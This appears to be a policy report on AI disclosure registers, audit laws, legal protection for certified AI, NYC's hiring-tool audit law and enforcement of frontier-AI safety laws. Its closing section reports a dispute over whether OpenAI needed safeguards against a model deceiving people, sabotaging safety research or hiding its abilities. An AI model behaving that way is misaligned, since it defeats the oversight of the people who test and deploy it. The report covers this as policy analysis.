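**China's algorithm filing.** Since March 2022, China has required companies to file the recommendation algorithms used in services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In 2023 it extended this duty to tools that generate synthetic media. Companies must display their filing number in their app or on their website, so users and rivals can notice if it is missing. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and later lists brought the total into the thousands. A separate list of generative AI services, whose providers must pass the numerical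 tests, had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

The public entries in China's register name the company, the product and the type of algorithm, and briefly describe how it works and what it is for. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, who studied the register for the Carnegie Endowment in 2022, found that companies give officials far more, including information about training data and a security self-assessment. The register is probably the best of the three at getting companies to file, since regulators can penalise a service that does not, but it gives the public very little basis for questioning the regulator's judgement.

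### The G7 reporting framework

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire for companies to report how they apply the code. The questionnaire covers risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and wider benefits to society. The OECD publishes the companies' own answers on one website without checking whether they are true.

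The first 20 participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, and much smaller organisations, but not Meta or xAI. Because the questions are shared, readers can fairly easily compare what kinds of practice companies describe, such as whether they use outside testers. But most of the answers are free text, so readers cannot compare how well the companies do these things. One company could write "we use external experts" about a two-hour exercise and another about a two-month investigation. Adding a few numerical fields, such as the number of days outsiders spent testing, would help more than adding topics.

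### When a template does harm

A government that fixes a template too early may keep collecting answers to the wrong questions. A model card from 2019 has no section on the tools an AI agent can use, though these now matter greatly for safety. The Commission's template has a similar problem when a model is first released. It includes a question about whether the provider trained the model on users' conversations with that model. A new model has had hardly any, so OpenAI could answer "no" for GPT-6 Astra and then, in the next box, disclose that it may use conversations from ChatGPT. The first answer would mislead a hurried reader.

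The usual way to keep a disclosure template current is to leave it out of the statute, number its versions and review them regularly. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed rapid updating among its drafting principles, and the Commission can revise the training-content template without amending the AI Act. But frequent changes prevent readers from comparing this year's answers with last year's. Keeping a small core of fields unchanged and publishing a table that matches old fields to new ones would keep most answers comparable.

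Templates also encourage stock answers. Once a company's lawyers have approved a paragraph about "filtering for quality and safety", the company has good reason to reuse it for each model, even if the filters have changed. The Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for companies' financial and public reports, warns that unnecessary detail can hide important information. Following existing accounting standards, it advises companies to disclose only information that could influence a reader's decision.

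Letting a company decide what is important enough to mention suits an annual report better than a safety disclosure, because readers cannot tell whether an omitted fact was unimportant or embarrassing. A better template would require a short set of numbers, dates and names, followed by free text for anything the required fields do not cover. Each required field should accept only an answer or one of three reasons for its absence: "unknown", "not applicable" or "withheld", with an explanation. This would make evasion much easier to see, though a company could still lie.

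The evidence on the training-content template is encouraging for small firms, though the burden on them is a fair concern. Blankvoort and colleagues judged three of the five early summaries to be of good quality, those from the Swiss public project, Hugging Face and Bria. All three are far smaller than Microsoft, whose document came last. Small projects may find the form easier because they use fewer data sources and have fewer secrets to protect. The template also lightens its most laborious task for smaller companies, which have to list only the top 5% of the domains they crawled or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

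A standard form can also save a small company work. If 50 customers each send a vendor their own questionnaire, and each questionnaire takes four hours to complete, the vendor spends 200 hours on them. A single form that took 40 hours and satisfied most of the customers would save much of that time. Customers are more likely to accept the form if it includes the test conditions and error rates they would otherwise ask for.

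## Legal credit for being assessed

A government can reward companies that hire an auditor instead of requiring every company to hire one. The most disputed reward is protection in court. California's legislature first considered giving certified AI systems almost complete protection from lawsuits. A year and a half later, it settled on a much weaker rule that lets a court treat an audit as evidence.

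### Six rewards

Suppose a developer sells driving software to a taxi company, and one of the taxis kills a pedestrian. An outside assessor had approved the software. To win a negligence suit against the developer, the pedestrian's family ordinarily has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. The first five rewards in the table are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and the last works outside the courts.

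| Reward | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The family must still prove negligence. The developer can show the court the audit, and the court decides how much it matters. |
| Reduced fine | A regulator must still prove a violation but fines the developer less. The family's claim is unaffected. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer proves that it had a certificate. The court then assumes that it took care unless the family produces evidence that it did not. |
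| Affirmative defence | Even if the family proves negligence, the developer wins by proving that it had a certificate. |
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim, however careless the developer was. |
| Access to public contracts | Nothing changes in court, but a city buys driving software only from developers with an assessment. |

How much an affirmative defence protects a developer depends on what the developer must prove to use it. If a certificate is enough, the defence is close to immunity, but if the developer must also prove that it followed a long list of good practices, the defence could protect it less than a presumption would.

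### How SB 813 lost its shield

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury was an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". In one of its examples, a company noticed serious safety problems in certified driving software, put vehicles using it on the road anyway and killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the developer liable.

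In April the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that covered only developers. The taxi company would have lost its protection. The developer would have kept very little, because the family could have overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A family suing for negligence needs such evidence anyway, so the presumption would probably have changed few cases.

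The bill stalled in 2025. That October its sponsor, the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, planned to try again with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By January 2026 the bill's summary no longer included the presumption, and the trade association TechNet complained in a Senate floor analysis that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The final rule came from amendments in July, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

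SB 813's treatment of audits as evidence probably adds little to what courts would have done without it. Courts have long treated common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, without letting it settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although most tugboat owners did not supply them. SB 813 makes it harder for a judge to exclude an audit as irrelevant, but the jury can still give the audit no weight.

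It is also unclear which audits count. The text GovBuddy reproduces refers to an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter", but the legislature had removed the commission that would have written the standards. The Government Operations Agency now has to consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify them. Until the agency identifies standards, a developer cannot be sure its audit qualifies.

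The rule could also help the family, because it makes the audit relevant whatever its result. A report that warned of a braking fault would be strong evidence that the developer knew about it. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise against commissioning an audit unless they expect a favourable result.

### The argument over protection in court

Fathom proposed that a company face less legal risk if it met a higher standard of care than the law requires and an independent body verified this. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios that the result would be "less risk than the industry standard". Fathom also argued that expert bodies could update their requirements as the technology changed, much as private bodies set accounting standards.

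This argument has some merit. A jury decides what counted as reasonable care years after an accident, when the danger looks obvious, and a developer would find it more useful to know the standard beforehand. But Fathom was not a neutral adviser, because it hoped to become a certifier. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

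The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company could already tell a court it had followed good safety standards. They saw no reason for victims to lose their claims if the certifier's standards were poor. Trial lawyers have an interest in keeping lawsuits possible, but this was a good objection to the first draft, which protected a certified product however weak the certification was.

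A coalition of advocacy groups gave the example of a certified armed drone that accidentally shot down a passenger plane. Under the first draft, the developer would have kept its protection even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate. The committee added that a company using certified software would have a reason not to investigate the software's dangers, since anything it learned might help prove intentional misconduct.

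Business groups opposed the bill too, even though it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill left terms such as "heightened care" undefined and excluded industry from the certifying bodies.

### When a company would buy an assessment

A company that considers only its legal costs will buy an assessment if

cost of assessment < expected liability without it − expected liability with it.

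Suppose the driving software has a 10% chance of causing a fatal crash in a given year, a court would award $10 million, and the family would have a 60% chance of winning. The developer's expected liability is

0.10 × 0.60 × $10 million = $600,000 a year.

The table uses invented but plausible figures for how much each reward would reduce the family's chance of winning.

| Reward | Family's chance of winning | Expected liability | Saving |
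|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $600,000 | – |
| Evidence | 55% | $550,000 | $50,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 45% | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Affirmative defence | 5% | $50,000 | $550,000 |

If the assessment costs $300,000, it is worth buying only if it provides the affirmative defence. On these figures, TechNet was right that the later versions of SB 813 offered companies little.

But an assessment can also prevent accidents. Suppose the assessor finds a fault, and repairing it cuts the yearly chance of a crash to 5%. Even if the audit only counts as evidence, expected liability falls to

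0.05 × 0.55 × $10 million = $275,000.

The saving is now $325,000, so the assessment pays for itself if the repair costs less than $25,000. A modest reward therefore attracts companies that expect to learn something from an assessment, while a very strong one also attracts companies that only want the certificate.

### A strong shield and a weak audit

Suppose the developer keeps the chance of a fatal crash at 10% by paying $400,000 a year for staff who monitor the taxis. Without them the chance would be 20%. If the developer has no legal protection, dismissing the staff would add $600,000 to its expected liability, so it keeps them. With the affirmative defence, dismissing them would add only $50,000, so the developer could save $350,000 a year while the chance of a fatal crash doubled.

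A good assessor would notice. Suppose it has a probability q of discovering that the staff are gone and withdrawing the certificate before a crash. The developer's yearly costs, in thousands of dollars, are

keeping the staff: 400 + 50 = 450

dismissing them: 100 × (1 − q) + 1,200 × q.

The two are equal when q, the chance that the assessor catches the change, is about 0.32. Below that, the protection makes the roads more dangerous. An assessor that visited only once would not catch the change that often. The committee also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers competing for clients lower their standards.

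American law gives makers of medical devices more protection from lawsuits when the federal regulator reviews the device more thoroughly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the regulator's full approval of a device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety. The regulator spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review. In 1996, the Court had refused to give the same protection to devices that went through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours and was for devices similar to ones already on sale.

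An AI law could follow the same principle. A compliance audit might count only as evidence, while months of testing followed by continuous monitoring might create a presumption. A complete defence would be hard to justify with current audit methods, because even good audits can miss deliberate deception by a developer.

Protection in court is also a poor reward for reducing catastrophic risk, so for such risks legal credit cannot replace a duty to be assessed. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million. But a developer worth $50 billion cannot pay more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $5 million, and legal protection is worth no more than that to it.

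### Texas and the EU

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to some companies that examine themselves. It bans a short list of intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, or with another recognised framework. It can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback.

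Suppose a hiring vendor's internal review finds that an engineer deliberately set a tool to reject older applicants. The vendor could use the defence, which gives it a reason to look for violations it might otherwise prefer not to find. But the defence does not itself require the vendor to fix the tool or have an outsider confirm that it follows the framework. NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance, and its section on generative AI suggests more than 200 actions without setting a minimum number, so courts will have to decide how many are enough.

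Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence would not affect the pedestrian's family. They could still sue for negligence under ordinary Texas law.

The EU's presumption of conformity also applies mainly against regulators. If a provider follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, an authority that thinks the provider's procedures fall short of the AI Act has to show why.

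Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models get less legal credit than this. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and it must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. For example, it might reduce a €12 million fine to €9 million. Developers that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

None of this would necessarily protect a developer from an injured person's claim. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. A court can consider whether a product met safety rules, but meeting them is not a general defence. If the product broke a relevant mandatory safety rule, the court presumes it was defective. The EU therefore gives companies credit with regulators while leaving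 most victims' claims intact, which is a better arrangement than the one in the first draft of SB 813.

### Public contracts

A government can also refuse to buy from companies that have not been assessed. Cloud services usually need a security assessment under the FedRAMP programme, traditionally done by an accredited outside assessor, before US federal agencies can use them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies when they buy language models. California has begun to require AI vendors seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

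Rewarding assessed companies with government contracts has a clear advantage over protecting them in court, because it does not make it harder for accident victims to win compensation. A government can also write precise conditions into a contract and cancel it if the vendor breaks them. A vendor that knowingly lies about meeting the conditions to win federal money can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

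The reward is worth little to a developer that sells almost nothing to governments. It can also give a government too much influence over a company's products if officials add conditions unrelated to safety.

### Using one assessment under several laws

If a proper audit costs $3 million and three states each require their own, a developer pays $9 million for work that largely overlaps. Legislators can reduce this waste by letting developers submit an assessment done for another law.

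Illinois can treat a developer as complying with its act if the developer follows an equivalent federal rule. California has a similar clause for incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead. If the developer breaks that rule, it also breaks California's law, so the state can still take enforcement action.

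Equivalence is harder to judge for audits, because the federal audit in the FRONTIER Act would be narrower than the Illinois one. If Illinois accepted the federal audit as equivalent, nobody would have to check a developer's public statements or transparency reports. Illinois could avoid this by accepting it for the framework and requiring a short extra report on whatever else the Illinois audit covers.

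SB 813 directs California's agency to avoid duplication where practicable, including by accepting audits done under "substantially similar requirements". The act does not require audits, so this will save companies little at first. The provision would become more useful if California later made audits compulsory.

### Federal preemption

Congress can go further and override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included a three-year preemption. Roll Call reported that the idea had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. The two narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute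 that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the change.

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. States could still:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
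- regulate how companies and people use AI;
- protect children from harm caused by AI;
- set conditions for their own purchases.

The pedestrian's family could therefore still sue for negligence. SB 813's rule on evidence would probably survive too, because it places no obligation on developers. Senator Jerry McNerney argued in a statement from his office that if the federal government overrides state AI laws, "standards will be the only tool" left to make AI safe. He overlooked purchasing, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states.

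The word "new" is ambiguous. It might mean only obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, in which case the existing Illinois audit requirement would survive, or it might mean any obligation beyond the federal requirements. On the second reading, states could lose their power as soon as the bill became law, up to a year before developers had to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

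The preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. The bill also allows officials to raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not to lower them. If a small company trained a dangerous model below those thresholds, a state could not require an audit, and federal officials could not require one without a new law.

The bill would also protect the licensed bodies that assess the biggest developers. Nobody could sue one over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would need "clear and convincing" proof, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill probably grants this immunity because a small assessor could not pay for a catastrophe or buy insurance against one, and might refuse the work. But the bill would protect an assessor that ignored an obvious danger almost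 as well as a careful one. A cap on damages would keep assessors in business while still giving them a financial reason to be careful.

### One national rule or several state ones

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a uniform standard to avoid what they call a patchwork of state regulations, according to Capitol Releases. TechNet told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that Ohio was considering its own scheme for independent verification and Connecticut a pilot programme, and that the states' ideas of best practice might be technically incompatible. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar objection to California's two laws on auditors.

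A national rule also suits the danger because a model released in California can cause a catastrophe in Ohio, and a federal agency can use classified information that a state office cannot. Even some supporters of state laws want Congress to act. OpenAI backed both California laws while calling for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, and Governor Newsom asked for national regulation when he signed the laws.

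The main argument for letting states continue is that nobody yet knows which kind of assessment works. Illinois will try compulsory audits, New York can write detailed rules, and California is starting with standards for auditors. If Congress had fixed a national rule in 2025, it might well have copied California's law, which does not require audits. States can also act when Congress does not, which is how Illinois Governor Pritzker justified signing his state's law.

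State experiments will provide less evidence about safety than this argument implies. A frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so nobody can compare catastrophes in Illinois with those in California. Officials can instead compare the assessments, for example by how many serious problems each kind of audit finds and how much it costs. They will need the full reports to do this, but Illinois officials will normally get redacted ones.

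Congress could also set a minimum and let states require more, as it did for the privacy of medical records. Rules could still vary by state, but if states had to accept a federal audit for whatever it covered, a developer would pay only once to be audited on the requirements they share. Overriding stronger state laws would be easier to justify after a federal scheme had worked for a few years.

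## New York City's audit law for hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require outside bias audits of commercial AI. It began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144, on 5 July 2023 against employers that use certain software to choose people for jobs or promotions. Because employers must publish their audit results, researchers can count how many have complied, and they have found very few.

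### What employers must do

The council passed the law in 2021. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces it, proposed two versions of the detailed rules before adopting a final one in April 2023. An employer or employment agency cannot use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

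- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other factor;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can request another selection process, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes as a right to "opt out". However, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that the employer does not have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one, for example to accommodate a disability.

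The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost about $547,000.

### The impact ratio

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the women's impact ratio is

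30% / 40% = 0.75.

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. Local Law 144, however, sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.1, can keep using the tool under this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

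The ratio is also an imprecise estimate. With 500 people in each group, a ratio of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.89, so the audit could not establish whether the tool's true ratio was above or below 0.8.

A tool can have a good ratio without being accurate. Software that picked applicants at random, for example, would score close to 1.0. A poor ratio does not prove unfairness either, because the men in the example may have had more relevant experience. To check whether they did, the auditor would have to compare equally qualified men and women, which the law does not require.

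For tools that give scores, a ratio based on the median can hide disparities in the decisions that matter most. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 50 people with the highest scores, and 45 of them are men, then 9% of the men and 1% of the women get an interview, a ratio of about 0.11.

The audit also leaves out age and disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. New York's audit would not have tested for that. Auditors may also leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing meaningless figures, but as a result the audits Wright and colleagues read omitted a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

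### Searching for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students behaved like job applicants and spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
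|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

The sample does not represent all the city's employers. The researchers drew it mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates and from a list of leading internship providers. They also included employers from an earlier search for audits, which probably raised the share that had published one. The share among ordinary employers may have been even lower than 5%.

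Some audits were online but hard to find because the city keeps no central collection. One month after enforcement began, the Cornell team had already found reports from 14 employers. In September, Fleischer-Black could report on only five companies' results in *NYC AI Audit Law*, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

One innocent explanation for these low numbers is that few employers used tools covered by the law. Some may have stopped using them because of it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described employers doing so, and one company told the Cornell team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

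Outsiders cannot test this explanation because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance with the audit rule if 20 employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". A missing audit could mean that the employer has no tool, has a tool it considers exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit it prefers not to publish.

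The definition makes exemption easy to claim. Suppose an employer bases 40% of each applicant's mark on the software's score, 35% on an interview and 25% on experience. The law applies because the software has the most weight. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and cuts experience to 20%, the software no longer has more weight than every other factor, so the law stops applying even though the software is the same. Applicants cannot see the change.

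Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, traced this partly to lobbying. They read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

When the Cornell team emailed employers to check its results, 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. These employers may genuinely fall outside the law, or they may be taking advantage of a loose definition. Only about 7% of the employers responded, so the survey is weak evidence for either explanation.

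Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. The law would then apply to some tools that hardly affect decisions, but employers could no longer avoid it by changing a formula. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software, which would make it easier to tell whether an employer that has posted no audit should have done so.

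### Fear of lawsuits

An employer that finds a low ratio has a good reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use it as evidence of discrimination. No federal rule protects employers that publish audits under a local law.

Suppose publication would raise an employer's chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case by five percentage points. The expected cost is

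0.05 × $5 million = $250,000.

If the employer stays silent for a year, it risks a penalty of at most about $547,000 for using one tool. Staying silent is therefore cheaper unless the chance of receiving the full penalty is above about 46%. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaint to the city under the law.

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and taken it down before their search. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

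Auditors' direct accounts of withheld reports are better evidence that employers hide bad results than the small number of low ratios in published reports. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors said that many or even most tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Both claims can be true, because the first counts ratios and the second counts tools. Each report contained about 30 ratios on average, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough for a tool to break the rule. If the nine low ratios came from nine different reports, most of the audited tools would have broken it.

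Federal regulators are less of a threat than they were in 2023. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal results. Private lawsuits remain a risk. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed older applicants to pursue a collective case against Workday, which sells hiring software.

### Audits that depend on vendors' data

Most employers rent their hiring software, but the law puts no duty on the vendor, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The employer hires and pays the auditor, who often has to persuade the vendor to hand over data.

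Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists working with the law. One said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and others described confidentiality agreements that kept necessary data from them. Missing data can delay an audit or make its results unreliable. The rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' sex or race, but interviewees reported that some auditors still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

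The rules also left much of the method to the auditor, including, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily select records that gave "stellar results". Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and treated it as independent. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list the reliability of data among the law's problems. They work for an audit firm and built software to automate these audits.

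Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, which helps when each has few applicants but can hide discrimination by one of them. Suppose ten employers each have the same number of applicants, half men and half women, and all of them select 40% of the men. Nine also select 40% of the women, but the tenth selects only 10%. The pooled rate for women is 37%, so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.93, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.25.

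The interviews are good evidence of how audits can go wrong, but not of how often they do. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors who had published reports declined to take part. Several interviewees also sell advice on data and responsible AI, so they have an interest in describing employers as unprepared.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the audit called the enforcement system "ineffective".

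The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The 17 were not proven violations, and several could have come from one company, but the gap is still concerning. City officials had not used their own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

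The 32 companies that officials reviewed came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published an audit. Because the review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, officials could not tell from it how many others were using covered tools without an audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, which was a poor method because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected her. Applicants who tried to complain might also have failed to reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% never reached it. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

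The sources disagree about whether the department can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it may but rarely does. Officials could at least have searched employers' websites, as the students did. But under the current definition, if they found no audit, they still could not have known whether the employer had broken the law.

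### What has changed since

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, create a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had identified.

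Those refusals may not last under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and has taken a more forceful approach in his first ten months. It describes the department's work in general, including consumer protection, so it does not show that the department is checking more hiring tools.

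New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithms and automated employment tools affect employees. If the study counts the employers that use hiring software and records how much weight they give it, researchers could finally estimate how many of those employers should have published an audit.

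## Detecting and punishing breaches

Suppose the developer builds a model that scores 63% on its biological-weapons questions, after promising extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more. It releases the model without the safeguards and describes it in the transparency report as "below our threshold". The developer has broken its own framework and published a false statement. For the law to deter this, someone has to notice the breach, an authority has to get the evidence, and the likely penalty has to outweigh what the developer gained by releasing early. American state laws help outsiders notice breaches, but their fines are tiny for the largest developers. The EU can impose much larger fines but has only begun to investigate.

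### Which breaches the laws punish

California's penalty rule (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law) covers four breaches: failing to publish or file a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Illinois adds a fifth, failing to have the yearly audit.

| Breach | California and New York | Illinois | EU, models with systemic risk |
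|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing or filing a required document | Punishable | Punishable | Punishable |
| False statement | Punishable if it concerns catastrophic risk or the framework | Same | Punishable if it answers an official request |
| Breaking one's own framework | Punishable | Punishable | Only if this also breaches the AI Act |
| Not having an audit | No audit duty | Punishable | No audit duty |
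| Bad audit result | No audit duty | Not punishable in itself | No audit duty |

The developer in the example could face at least two penalties in California, one for the release and one for the statement. If it honestly and reasonably believed that the model had scored 57%, the good-faith exception would excuse the statement but not the release, because the exception does not apply to breaches of the framework.

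The penalties in California's and Illinois's laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that lied about its weapons tests would break both laws but face no fine under either.

The federal FRONTIER Act would fine frontier developers of any size, but its ban on false statements is much narrower. In the U.S. House text, the ban covers only statements in transparency reports, and only if the developer knows they are inaccurate or misleading. An executive who falsely told a conference that every model had passed its weapons tests would not break this rule.

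### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under California's law came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a high-risk model without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had activated the safeguards for high-risk models, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

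*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that the framework also required a second set of safeguards, against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed the second set only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

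The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored the California law, thought the framework was unambiguous.

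Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it should have corrected the wording before the release. A developer that can interpret an unclear promise after the fact can choose the meaning that suits the model it has just built. But the state would have to persuade a court that the framework required the second set of safeguards, and the ambiguous wording makes that difficult.

The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public may never learn whether there was one unless the state sues.

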